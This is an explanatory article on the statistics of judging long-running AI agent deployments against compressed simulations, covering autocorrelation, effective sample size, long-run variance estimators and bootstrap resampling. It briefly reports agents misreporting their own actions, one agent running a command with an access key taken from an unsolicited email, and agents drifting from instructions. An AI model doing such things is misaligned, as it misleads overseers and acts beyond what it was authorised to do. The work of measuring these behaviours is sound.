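# Inference from one or a few long-running AI agent deployment histories

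## What a deployment history is and what it is asked to show

A deployment history is the time-ordered record of one AI agent's behaviour in real use, with its memory carried forward. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to send messages, run commands and edit files over many steps, without a person choosing each one. The prompts, tools, memory system and surrounding code that make the model an agent are called scaffolding. These agents now run for weeks or months. Each leaves a single long record in which the days depend on each other, because a note the agent saved to memory on Monday affects what it does on Tuesday.

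Few developers can wait months for a test result, so laboratories build compressed runs, which simulate a long deployment of an agent in much less real time. They can build as many of these as the budget allows. Only real use can settle whether the runs resemble reality, and it usually supplies only one or a few histories. A mismatch is any difference between the real process and the one the compressed runs produce. Even a mismatch large enough to matter can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in one agent's behavior, or from chance in which agent was deployed.

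### Why researchers compress months into hours

An agent can change after deployment even if its model stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) traces this to memory. The agent loses details when it condenses its past into summaries, similar entries pile up and crowd out the one it needs, and old values remain after the facts have changed. Routine maintenance, such as swapping in a newer model, can also remove things the agent used to know. Testing a freshly started agent does not reveal these problems. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the tested models did extremely well on static, single-turn benchmarks, but many agents still drifted under pressure from their context. The paper recommends long-horizon simulation before deployment. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for studying populations of agents, says the important dynamics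 take weeks to months, longer than the usual evaluations last.

Compressing a deployment saves time and also gives researchers control. In a production log, a wrong answer might come from a fact that was lost, crowded out or out of date, and nobody knows which facts the agent should have held. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench so that they would know those facts. A program generates a timeline of facts, later revises some of them, surrounds some with similar facts, and inserts them into ordinary-looking conversations. The agent goes through the conversations one session at a time and updates its memory after each. At scheduled checkpoints, it answers questions about the planted facts, which does not change its memory. A fixed rule, rather than a language model, compares each answer with the answer key.

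The main runs have 50 simulated sessions, about 122,000 tokens of text, with ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. Each pairing of a memory system with a model goes through 18 timelines, three in each of six scenarios such as a research assistant or a software planner. Longer runs reach 200 sessions. The study covers about 400 runs, ten memory systems and six models. To isolate the effect of maintenance, the researchers replaced the model at session 30 in some runs and compared each with a paired run that kept the old model, a comparison that production teams cannot make because they cannot rewind a live agent.

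When gpt-4o-mini kept its own notes in AgingBench, 76 percent of the planted facts had dropped out of memory by the last checkpoint; with the newer gpt-6-luna, the figure was 9 percent. But AgingBench measures whether an agent remembers, which is narrower than whether it behaves as its operators want. Accuracy also fell across the memory systems and scenarios tested when AgingBench replaced direct questions with more realistic requests that depended on a remembered fact without stating it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". AgingBench therefore advises reading the question scores as a rough upper bound on deployed reliability.

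The general weakness of a compressed run is its dependence on the designers' guesses about how often facts change, how many look-alikes appear and what the users want. If those guesses are wrong, all four hundred runs repeat the error, and adding more makes the answer more precise but no more accurate about the world.

One response is to put more of the world into the simulation. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market prices and social-media posts on a simulated clock that advances only when the agent chooses to wait. The events date from after March 1, 2026, so the models could not have seen them in training. But the agent's actions don't change the replayed events, and prices move as they did in reality whatever it does. Only a record of real use shows how the world reacts to the agent, such as whether a customer who gets a bad answer asks differently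 the next day or leaves.

### The real histories that exist

The length of a history depends on what counts as the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines continuity by the agent's recorded identity, its memory, and its body of code, prompts and tools. On this view, the model, the server, the chat window and the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) can all be replaced. The paper notes that such continuity does not establish equivalent behaviour. This definition suits deployment histories well enough. Replacing the model does not end the history, because the memory continues, but the analyst has to record the date of the change. If someone copies the memory to two servers and runs both copies, the history splits into two that share a past.

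The AI Village, run by the charity AI Digest, is the largest public record by volume. Its agents have their own computers, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals such as organising an event. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* begins on April 2, 2025, and in July 2026 it held about 1.14 million computer-use turns by 31 agents and about 165,000 memory entries. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that after every 40 actions, the scaffolding prompts the agent to write down what to keep. New entries are added to the old ones, and when the memory grows too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter. The memory persists indefinitely, even though the agents get a new goal most weeks and the operators make changes to the scaffolding, which they log by date.

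For most purposes, the thirty-one agents provide fewer than thirty-one histories. The project began with four agents, so at most four records go back to the start. The agents also talk to each other all day, and one agent's mistake can spread to another.

The remaining long records mostly come from one person and one system. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on a single agent that ran for 23 days, 19 of them operating days, and produced 24,035 cycle-log entries. Brady calls the evidence anecdotal and uses it to illustrate what the architecture can support. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) covers 115 days of the agent environment in Alzahrani's own academic work, with 75,671 log records recovered from 96 active days. Alzahrani acknowledges that he was the user, designer, data source and analyst, and that he had no control group. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig,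 2026) covers eight months of one continuous line of coding sessions on a codebase of 633,000 lines, but continuous instrumentation started only in July 2026, so the measured part is two months long. Those measurements count failures in the software that serves the agent's memory, not the agent's own conduct. Helwig wrote the paper partly because earlier work had studied decaying agent memory on benchmarks, without an operational record from production for comparison.

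*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents used models from several developers, the researchers rebuilt parts of the system during the run, and the analysis leaves out one outage. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies a commercial agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Each interview is a separate encounter with a different candidate, so this record fits the idea of one continuing agent more loosely. It is still the closest of these records to what a comparison needs, because reviewers repeatedly scored the same quality against the same rubric. Project Vend, in which Anthropic let an agent run a small shop, is also a real deployment. The other records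 mainly contain activity, such as messages, tool calls and memory entries, which someone has to turn into a measurement.

### From a log to a series

A series is a list of scores at known times. To get one from a log, the analyst chooses a behaviour, a rule for scoring it and a unit of time, and then records when the agent was not running or nobody was observing it. Alzahrani's framework requires a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a computation rule for every figure. In practice, most problems come from the denominator.

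The behaviour should be something a scorer can recognise in the record of actions, because the agent's own account is less reliable. AI Digest warns that agents, especially those on older models, sometimes misreport what happened, and advises checking their narration against the screenshots. The daily summaries in the same dataset have a similar weakness, since the language model that wrote them had no access to what happened inside the computer sessions.

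A longer unit of time puts more scored decisions into each point, which makes the points less noisy, but it gives fewer points and hides changes within the unit. Zhang and Esposito's batches came roughly every fortnight and mostly contained between 68 and 335 recordings. The raw rate of critical failures still ranged from zero to 11.1 percent across batches, with sampling errors of one to two percentage points, and five months of data gave 14 points. An analyst also has to choose which date to assign to each score. Reviewers in that study often signed off a score about a week after the interview. Zhang and Esposito tracked the agent by interview date because a series dated by sign-off would have shown changes late.

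Gaps in a deployment history are easy to miss. The AI Village runs on weekdays, and its day counter skips most weekends, so two consecutive numbers may be one calendar day apart or three. An analyst measuring how fast the agent's behaviour fades from one day to the next must decide whether the weekend counts as elapsed time. It may not count for an agent that is not running, but it certainly does for the websites and inboxes the agent works with. A day without a score is also different from a day with a score of zero, and the record should show whether the agent was off, the log was lost or the audit did not take place.

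Exposure means how much opportunity the behaviour had to occur. The Village now runs four hours a day and used to run fewer, so the number of errors per day would rise even if the agents stayed as careful as before. Alzahrani counted 889 events in which the environment recorded a failure, a check, a correction or a new rule. He reports a rate of 9.3 per active day, but the same count gives 7.7 per calendar day. Per hour of activity it gives 1.5 or 1.3, depending on whether he counts at most 30 or at most 60 minutes of each silence in the log as work. A laboratory that wanted to reproduce the rate in a compressed run would have to choose among these four, and to use a daily rate it would also have to decide how many hours a simulated day contains.

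Scores also depend on the reviewer. Zhang and Esposito write each score as the sum of the agent's actual state, the reviewer's severity and random error. Severity and random error distort the scores in different ways. Random error doesn't change the long-run average, but it makes each score noisier and lowers the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between observations of one history a fixed time apart. The random error in Tuesday's score is unrelated to the error in Wednesday's, so it adds to the variance of the scores but not to the covariance between days. Behaviour on one day therefore appears less related to behaviour on the next than it is.

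A reviewer's severity is a worse problem because it persists. In the interview study, one reviewer scored alone until May 21, when a second joined and took about half of every batch. The second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches, so his arrival lowered the batch averages by about 0.4 standard deviations and flattened the raw trend. After adjustment for the reviewers, the agent's scores improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. This adjustment was possible because both reviewers scored the same batches. The agent is the same within a batch, so a difference between their scores must come from the reviewers, assuming that neither got the harder recordings and neither grew stricter with time.

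If human auditors score the real agent and an automatic rule scores the compressed laboratory runs, a difference in strictness can't be distinguished from a difference in behaviour, even with a longer deployment history. The same scorers need to judge at least a sample of both, preferably without knowing which is which.

### An invented example

No published record includes all the figures needed for the arithmetic, so the example here is invented. Suppose an agent runs for 180 days, and each day auditors check some of its decisions and record the percentage that depart from its instructions. The daily percentages have a mean of 6.0 percent and a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, so most days fall between 4 and 8 percent. The lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one day's percentage and the next day's, is 0.6. A bad day therefore tends to be followed by another,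 though the effect wears off within about a week.

The laboratory in the invented example has made twenty compressed runs of 180 simulated days each, with the same setup and scoring. In each run, the laboratory calculated the mean rate at which the agent departed from its instructions. These twenty means average 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. The real agent's rate is 1.5 percentage points above that average, and the question is whether this difference is a mismatch.

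An analyst who ignored random error in the auditors' scores would think the agent recovered from a bad spell faster than it does. In the same example, the standard deviation of 2.0 gives a variance of 4.0, and the autocorrelation of 0.6 gives a covariance of 2.4 between neighbouring days. If scoring error accounted for 1.0 of the 4.0, the behaviour itself would have a variance of 3.0 and an autocorrelation of 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8.

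### Fluctuation within a run and variance between runs

A day's score has three parts: the average for agents with this setup, this agent's lasting difference from that average, and that day's fluctuation. Averaging over many days shrinks the fluctuation but not the lasting difference, which is the same every day. The between-run variance is how much this lasting difference varies across runs or deployments with the same setup. In the invented example, the spread of 1.0 among the run means comes mostly from this variation, with a small part from daily fluctuation that remains after averaging over 180 days.

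Copies of the same agent can perform differently under the same instructions. Jin and colleagues repeated runs with the same model, scaffolding and replayed weeks, then divided the variation in scores among its causes for the five strongest models on each task. Differences between repeated runs accounted for the most variation on every task, more than the choice of model or the choice of mechanism for waking the agent. Some of these differences concerned single events, such as whether to send one alert, and would average out in a longer test. Others lasted through a whole run, as when an agent fell into the habit of sleeping too long, forgot its instruction, or used up its budget before the end. They regard these persistent behaviours as a challenge of long-lived tasks rather than as noise in the evaluation.

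Such accidents persist through the agent's memory. Binksmith mentions that a Village agent sometimes drops from its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account, and never tweets again. A second copy of the agent that happened to keep that fact would go on tweeting for months, and the two records would differ on every later day because of one sentence in one memory rewrite.

So 180 days of scores from one agent can't be treated as scores from 180 separate agents. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, from using the average score as an estimate for agents with this setup in general. The calculation uses the invented numbers and assumes that real deployments differ from each other as much as the compressed runs do, and that the single days in the last row are picked at random from each agent's deployment.

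| Data in hand | Scores | Separate agents | Typical error for agents of this setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 180 days | 180 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 agents, 180 days each | 3,600 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 180 agents, one day each | 180 | 180 | 0.17 |

The top and bottom rows have the same number of scores, but their errors differ by a factor of six. Whole runs differ by 1.0, so the gap of 1.5 points between the real agent and the laboratory is only one and a half times the variation between runs, and a compressed run that far from the average would not be surprising. An analyst who overlooked this variation would divide the daily standard deviation of 2.0 by the square root of 180 and report an error of 0.15. The gap would then be ten standard errors and would seem conclusive.

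The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication in 1984, in a review of field experiments in which researchers had taken many samples from one plot and analysed them as if they came from many plots. It can happen just as easily in the laboratory. Ten checkpoints on each of 18 AgingBench timelines give 180 scores, but those scores come from only 18 separate runs.

The daily scores of one agent are still good evidence about that agent. An operator who wants to know how often her own agent departs from its instructions has 180 days of relevant data, though any dependence between days makes those data less informative. The scores are weaker evidence about agents she has not deployed. Comparing them with compressed runs usually involves a conclusion about those other agents, because the laboratory made its runs to predict what agents of this kind do in general.

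### What a comparison can ask

Whether the compressed runs match reality is too vague a question to test, because they can differ from it in the level of the behaviour, its trend, its variability or the rate of particular events. Agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the others. For example, an agent whose level stays near 6 percent for 180 days has the same average level as one that climbs steadily from 3 to 9 percent, but operators would treat the two differently.

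To compare levels, the analyst uses averages, which are 6.0 and 4.5 in the invented example. Both averages must use the same scoring rule and the same denominator, and the analyst also needs some idea of how much whole runs differ from one another.

The aim of studying a trend is to find drift, a lasting change in the agent's behaviour over its deployment, as opposed to temporary fluctuation. This requires dates, a log of everything the operators changed, and a way to convert simulated time into real time. AgingBench counts time in sessions, and its fiftieth session could be in the second week of a deployment or the third month, depending on how people use the agent. An average can hide drift. Helwig's monitoring recorded 85 failures in 60 days, or 1.4 a day, but 84 of them occurred in the first three weeks, while he was still repairing the new system, and only one occurred after that.

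Measuring variability within a history requires closely spaced scores with few gaps and a known amount of scoring error. Ten checkpoints spread over 50 sessions cannot show whether bad days come in clusters. Measuring variability between deployments requires several deployments, because a single history, however long, contains no information about it.

An event rate depends on exposure and on a definition of the event written before anyone examines the history. Frequent events provide enough data for an estimate. Brady's agent, for example, had 714 language model timeouts in 23 days. The events that worry operators are rarer. One of the OpenLife agents took an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Masumori and colleagues describe this as a warning rather than a catastrophe. It was one incident among six agents in about twelve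 weeks, and it would hardly have changed a daily average of that agent's conduct.

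## How dependence between days shrinks the sample

The standard error of 0.15 percentage points, calculated by dividing the daily standard deviation by the square root of 180, is too small even for a claim about this one agent. That calculation assumes that the days are independent. If Monday's score was low because of a problem that persisted into Tuesday, Tuesday's score partly repeats the information in Monday's.

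### Why one day resembles the next

Memory is the most obvious cause of dependence between days. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks before starting a new one. When the new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. One agent, which answers questions about health records, started with 100 stored tasks and worked through 2,392 more. It got 13 percent of the answers right when it saved all its work, and 39 percent when the researchers let it save only correct work. For an agent that classifies network attacks, the same change raised accuracy only from 60 to 63 percent, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on the agent.

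Deleting a bad memory may not stop an agent from repeating an error if records of the resulting actions remain. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent follows a faulty rule from its notes, the faulty actions go into its work records, and the agent later derives a new rule with the same fault from those records. The paper's evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which fits the loop but doesn't prove it. Helwig saw something similar in real use, when three sessions in a row each proposed building a subsystem that already existed, although the agent had the design documents each time. An auditor would have counted these as three errors, though they probably had one cause.

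Days can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the agent's memory. A week-long task puts the same kind of decision into seven daily scores, and a customer who makes awkward requests tends to come back. These similarities would remain even if the operator wiped the agent's memory every night.

The dependence can also be negative. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports on a 2026 experiment in which language models drew random numbers with their earlier draws in view. The models tended to jump away from recent values, so nearby draws were negatively correlated. Drawing numbers is very different from running a business inbox, but an agent that overcorrects after each complaint might behave the same way. Its days would then give a more precise estimate of its average than the same number of independent days would.

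### From autocorrelation to effective sample size

Write x(t) for the score on day t, μ for the mean and σ² for the variance of the daily scores. The autocorrelation at lag k, for scores k days apart, is

ρ(k) = E[(x(t) − μ)(x(t+k) − μ)] / σ²

The autocorrelation function is the whole set of these values, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It determines how far the average of n days is likely to be from μ. The average is a sum of n scores divided by n, so its variance is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of days, divided by n². Each of the n days pairs with itself and contributes σ². There are n − k pairs of days that lie k days apart, each pair counts twice, and each time it contributes σ²ρ(k). Collecting the terms gives

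Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)], with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1.

If the correlations die out long before the end of the record, the factor (1 − k/n) is close to 1 at every lag k where ρ(k) is not negligible. The bracket is then close to its limit, τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρ(k). *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives both this limit and the exact formula. The product σ²τ is the long-run variance, which replaces the ordinary variance when the data are dependent. The effective sample size is n/τ, the number of independent days that would give an equally precise average. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, calls τ the autocorrelation time and describes it as the number of correlated observations that carry as much information as one independent observation.

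The simplest model of dependence is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each day keeps a fixed fraction φ of yesterday's deviation from the mean and adds a fresh random shock ε:

x(t) − μ = φ (x(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

After k days the fraction that remains is φ multiplied by itself k times, so ρ(k) = φᵏ. These values add up to φ/(1 − φ), which makes τ equal to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), and the effective sample size is

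n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

In the invented example, φ is 0.6 and τ is 1.6/0.4, or 4. Four days therefore carry as much information about the mean as one independent day, and 180 days carry as much as 45. The long-run variance is 16 instead of 4, and the standard error is 2.0/√45, or 0.30. The table gives results for 180 days with other values of φ.

| φ | Days per independent observation | Effective size of 180 days | Standard error of the average |
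|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 180 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 97 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9.5 | 0.65 |

The effective sample shrinks sharply as φ approaches 1. At φ = 0.9, half a year of daily scores gives about as much information about the agent's long-run rate as nine or ten independent scores. At φ = 0.6, this agent's own long-run rate lies roughly between 5.4 and 6.6 percent, and an operator who wanted to halve that range would have to wait until day 720.

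The formula uses only the lag-one correlation and takes all the others from the AR(1) model, so its result can be badly wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier variant of the example, that scoring error makes up a quarter of the daily variance and the underlying behaviour has an autocorrelation of 0.8. The scores still have a correlation of 0.6 at lag one. At lag two, however, their correlation is 0.48 instead of the 0.36 an AR(1) would give, and the relative gap widens at longer lags. Adding up these correlations gives τ = 7 instead of 4, so the 180 days are equivalent to about 26 independent days, and the standard error is 0.39. An analyst should at least check whether the lag-two correlation is close to the square of the lag-one correlation.

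### Estimating the long-run variance

Analysts who don't trust the AR(1) model can estimate the long-run variance directly from the record by summing the estimated autocorrelations, but they have to stop the sum at some lag or give later lags less weight. Deviations from a record's own average always sum to zero, so with the usual estimates, 1 + 2 Σ ρ(k) over all lags is exactly zero for every record. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, notes that stopping too early misses real dependence, stopping too late adds random fluctuation, and the estimate is unstable either way in small samples.

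The batch means method estimates the long-run variance without estimating autocorrelations. The analyst cuts the record into batches of equal length, averages each one, and multiplies the variance of those averages by the batch length. The result is close to the long-run variance if the batches are long enough to be nearly independent. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2020) uses about √n batches of √n observations, or roughly 12 batches of 15 days for a 180-day record. An overlapping version, which uses every run of 15 consecutive days, is less noisy.

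With 12 batches, the estimate in the invented example averages about 14, a little under the true 16, because the last days of one batch still resemble the first days of the next. Noise is a larger problem. *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator* (2019) gives the variance of the estimator as about twice the squared long-run variance divided by the number of batches. With 12 batches, the typical error is 41 percent, so the analyst may well report a standard error of 0.21 or of 0.33. Thirty batches of six days would give a steadier estimate, but it would average only 11. The same paper notes that the best batch size is still an open problem. If φ is 0.9, fifteen days are much too short, and the estimate averages about 35 when the truth is 76. *Gaussian Approximation and Output Analysis for High-Dimensional MCMC* (2024) makes the general point that slowly changing processes need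 longer batches, but longer batches also mean fewer of them in a record of given length.

Economists mostly use the Newey–West estimator. It takes the estimated autocovariances γ(k), which are the autocorrelations before division by the variance, and adds them up with weights that fall in a straight line to zero at a chosen lag S:

γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/S) γ(k), with the sum running over the lags below S.

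*HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) recommends S = 1.3√n, which is about 17 days here. The falling weights keep the estimate from going negative, but they also remove some of the real dependence. Even if the autocovariances were known exactly, the weighted sum would be about 14.

Both methods have a further weakness when used to build the usual 95 percent interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The number 1.96 is correct only when the long-run variance is known. A short record gives only a rough estimate of that variance, and intervals that ignore this are too narrow. In 2000, Nicholas Kiefer, Timothy Vogelsang and Helle Bunzel proposed letting S be a fixed fraction b of the record's length. The variance estimate then stays noisy however long the record grows, so they worked out how large the ratio of error to estimated standard error can get by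 chance when both are random. These fixed-b tests use critical values larger than 1.96. *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity* (2021) reports that they have more accurate false-alarm rates when dependence is strong.

Shao (2010), in *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series*, removes the choice of S as well. For an average, the steps are short:

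1. Subtract the record's average from every score.
2. Keep a running total of these deviations, from the first day to the last.
3. Square the running total on each day, add up the squares, and divide by n². Call the result W.
4. For any candidate value θ of the true mean, compute n(average − θ)²/W, and keep θ in the interval if this is below a tabulated critical value.

Long bad spells make the running totals stray far from zero, which makes W large and the interval wide. Twice W equals the Newey–West estimate with S set to the full length of the record, so Shao's method is the fixed-b test with b = 1. Twice W averages a third of the long-run variance and varies a lot, but the critical value, about 4.8 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96, allows for both. In the invented example, the interval would typically extend 0.7 to 0.8 points on either side of the average, compared with 0.6 if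 the analyst knew the long-run variance.

Shao describes self-normalisation as having "better size but less power", meaning that it raises fewer false alarms but is less likely to detect a real mismatch. In his simulations with 50 observations from an AR(1), every method he compared gave nominal 95 percent intervals that covered the true mean less than 95 percent of the time. Coverage fell quickly for the intervals based on the normal distribution as φ rose to 0.8. For a record of a few months, the self-normalised interval still seems the better default, since a false alarm may lead a laboratory to rebuild a sound simulation. Lazarus and colleagues offer a compromise for testing a single average. Their method estimates the long-run variance by fitting about 0.4 × n^(2/3) slow cosine waves to the record, and then uses ordinary t tables. For 180 days, that means 12 or 13 waves and a critical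 value of about 2.2.

All these intervals are valid for a single look on a date fixed in advance. An operator who recalculates every Friday has many chances to get an interval that misses the true value. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (2026) extends self-normalisation to confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the operator recalculates as the record grows.

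### Short records look more informative than they are

The estimate of φ is itself uncertain and usually too low, which makes the effective sample look larger than it is. Suppose a 30-day record falls mostly within a bad spell. Its average is then too high, and the analyst measures every deviation from that average. Days that were all bad by the agent's long-run standard look like a mix of good and bad, so the scores cross the record's average more often than they cross the long-run average.

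For an AR(1) with an unknown mean, the estimate of φ has an approximate bias of −(1 + 3φ)/n, a result dating to 1954 work by Marriott and Pope and by Kendall. With φ = 0.6 and 30 days, the bias is −2.8/30, or −0.09, so the estimate averages about 0.51. Using 0.51 to calculate the effective sample size gives about 10 independent observations, when the true figure is 7.5. With the full 180 days, the bias is only −0.016, and the calculated effective sample size is 47 instead of 45.

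An analyst can correct the average bias by solving for φ, which gives (n × estimate + 1)/(n − 3). *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019), written for medical trials on a single patient, uses a different expression for the bias and a milder correction, and calls the bias substantial in small samples. Neither correction reduces the random error in the estimate. With 30 days of data, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.15, so one analyst could get 0.36 and conclude that she has 14 independent observations, while another could get 0.65 and conclude that she has 6.

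Some dependence between days fades too slowly for a short record to reveal it. In a long-memory process, the correlations decline so gradually that their sum does not converge, so no fixed number of days is equivalent to one independent observation. *Bias corrected minimum distance estimator for short and long memory processes* (2018) examines such a process with 100 observations and shows that the expected estimates of the correlations fall quickly, like those of a short-memory series.

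Estimating φ from the compressed runs, which supply thousands of simulated days, assumes that their day-to-day dependence matches reality, and this is the one respect that the analyst can't check well. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a simulated series can resemble the real one in level and still change differently over time. It fits an AR(1) to the day-to-day style changes in each series and compares the two values of φ. This is a sensible check, but with a 30-day history the real φ would be too uncertain for the comparison to detect anything but a large difference.

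### Scoring every action

An agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day could supply a hundred thousand scores in 180 days, so scoring each decision may seem to solve the problem of a small sample.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how ignoring dependence can inflate the number of significant findings. Schessl measured 66 properties of 11,639 exchanges in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. A standard analysis that treated the exchanges as independent found 81 significant associations with labels such as manipulation, but only 47 remained significant after allowing for dependence within conversations. By Schessl's formula, a conversation of 500 exchanges with an autocorrelation of 0.94 carries about as much information as 15 independent exchanges. In 50 fresh conversations, 57 percent of the associations that survived the correction reappeared, compared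 with 30 percent of those that did not. All the conversations came from five users, so the exact proportions may not hold for other users.

The loss depends heavily on what the analyst scores. Running totals had an autocorrelation of 0.93, which reduced 11,639 exchanges to an effective 435. A measure of how far each exchange moved from the previous one had an autocorrelation of 0.06 and kept 10,394. Schessl therefore recommends analyzing differences rather than levels. That is good advice for studying change, but differences can't show whether the agent's level is 6.0 or 4.5, because the average daily difference depends only on the first and last scores.

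Smoothing does the opposite. When Schessl replaced one measure with its moving average, the autocorrelation rose from 0.06 to 0.70 and the effective sample fell from 10,394 to 2,033. Anyone who runs a statistical test on a seven-day average of an agent's error rate will have the same problem.

Low autocorrelation between neighbouring actions doesn't rule out a large loss of effective sample size over a long deployment. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at each successive token, found a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.061, and concluded that dependence reduces the effective sample size by only about 11 percent. That may be fair within a single answer, but over months, tiny correlations can last for thousands of actions and add up.

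In the variant of the invented example with scoring error, suppose the error arises because auditors check about 560 decisions a day, just enough to produce an error variance of 1.0. Two decisions on the same day then have a correlation of only 0.005, and the lag-one formula would discount the 100,000 rows by about one percent. Treating the rows as independent gives a standard error of 0.07, but the true standard error is 0.39. The average of all the rows equals the average of the 180 daily values, so it has the same standard error whether the data are stored by decision or by day.

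Checking more decisions removes some scoring error. In this variant, the long-run variance is 28, of which 27 comes from the agent's good and bad spells and 1 from scoring. Checking every decision the agent made would lower the standard error from 0.394 to 0.387.

### When a longer record doesn't help

Everything so far assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same throughout. If they don't, the estimates lose their meaning. Suppose an agent's error rate climbs steadily from 3 to 9 percent, plus independent daily noise of variance 1.0. The record has a mean of 6.0, a standard deviation of 2.0 and a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.75, even though the days have no influence on each other. *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021), which proposes a competing method, points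 out that fixed-b tests are also valid only under stationarity.

An agent that has just started is rarely stationary, because its memory is nearly empty. Simulations of air and water flows have a similar start-up problem, and *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) removes the start-up period before estimating any autocorrelation. An analyst could similarly drop an agent's first two weeks.

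That may still not be enough, because the process must also be ergodic. Here, that means the average over one long history approaches the average over all the histories that could have happened. A stationary process can fail to be ergodic when early events lock an agent into one of several lasting habits.

Suppose every agent with this setup settles permanently into one of two habits in its first two weeks. Three quarters learn to confirm unclear instructions, and they depart from instructions in 4.0 percent of decisions. The remaining quarter learn to guess, and they depart from instructions in 6.0 percent. The average over all possible deployments is 0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 6.0, or 4.5 percent.

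The real agent in the example is a guesser. After 180 days, its record gives an estimate of 6.0 with a standard error of 0.30. The standard error falls to 0.15 after 720 days and 0.07 after ten years. The estimate becomes a more precise measure of this agent's habit of guessing, but it never moves towards 4.5. An analyst who took it for an estimate of the population would become more confident in a wrong answer as the record grew.

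In this scenario, nothing is wrong with the compressed runs. If 15 of the 20 simulated agents learned to confirm and five learned to guess, the run means would average 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is close to what the laboratory found. The 1.5-point gap would only mean that the deployed agent learned to guess, the less common habit. The laboratory could see this by plotting its 20 run means, which would form two groups two points apart. The operator can't make this check with only one history.

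The autocorrelations don't reveal this problem either. Across all possible deployments, the correlation between two days from the same agent never falls below 0.16, however far apart they are, because both days share the agent's habit. An analyst can't see that floor in one agent's record, because measuring deviations from the agent's own average cancels out the habit. Dropping the first two weeks doesn't help, because the habit persists after the events that caused it.

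There is some evidence that agents' histories diverge in this way, but less evidence that their behaviour becomes fixed. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026), a simulation of characters living through many weeks, one character's memory summaries for week 40 focused on guilt about his family in one run, on avoiding things by writing in another, and on a promised visit in a third. The paper doesn't establish that these memories changed what the character did later. Jin and colleagues' agents, which slept too long for a whole run, come closer to showing a lasting habit, but those runs covered weeks rather than half a year.

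Real habits may also last a long time without being permanent. Suppose a guesser has a 1 percent chance each day of learning to confirm, and a confirmer has a third of that chance of slipping into guessing. The population still has one guesser for every three confirmers, but the process is now ergodic, so the average over a long enough record approaches 4.5. However, the habit's autocorrelation from one day to the next is 0.987. At that level, about 150 days of data are worth one independent observation of the habit, so the 180-day record is worth just over one.

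## Block bootstrap and other ways to resample one history

The bootstrap is another way to get a standard error from one record. Bradley Efron proposed it in 1979 for independent observations. The analyst treats the record as a stand-in for the process that produced it, draws thousands of artificial records from it, and measures how much their averages differ. This also works for a median, a 90th percentile or any other quantity calculated from a record. The difficulty with one deployment history is drawing artificial records whose days depend on each other as the real days do.

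### Why shuffling single days fails

The ordinary bootstrap draws 180 days at random, with replacement, from the 180-day record, so some days appear more than once and others not at all. We repeat this many times and average the scores in each new record. The standard deviation of those averages is the bootstrap standard error.

Because the picks are independent, a bad day in an artificial record is no more likely after a bad day than after a good one, and the autocorrelation of 0.6 disappears. In the invented example, the averages of the shuffled records have a standard deviation of 0.15, but the true standard error is 0.30. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.7 to 6.3 instead of from 5.4 to 6.6, and intervals built this way would contain the agent's long-run mean only about two times in three. Drawing a million artificial records instead of a thousand would not correct this error, because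 it would only estimate the 0.15 more precisely.

Shuffling works for testing whether time order matters. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* used a null model that keeps the values of a series but removes their order, to check whether the resemblance between simulated and human series could be due to chance.

### Resampling in blocks

Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, drew stretches of consecutive observations instead of single ones. Inside each stretch, or block, every day keeps its real neighbours. For a record of n days and blocks of b days, his moving-block bootstrap works as follows:

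1. List every stretch of b consecutive days. There are n − b + 1 of them, and they overlap.
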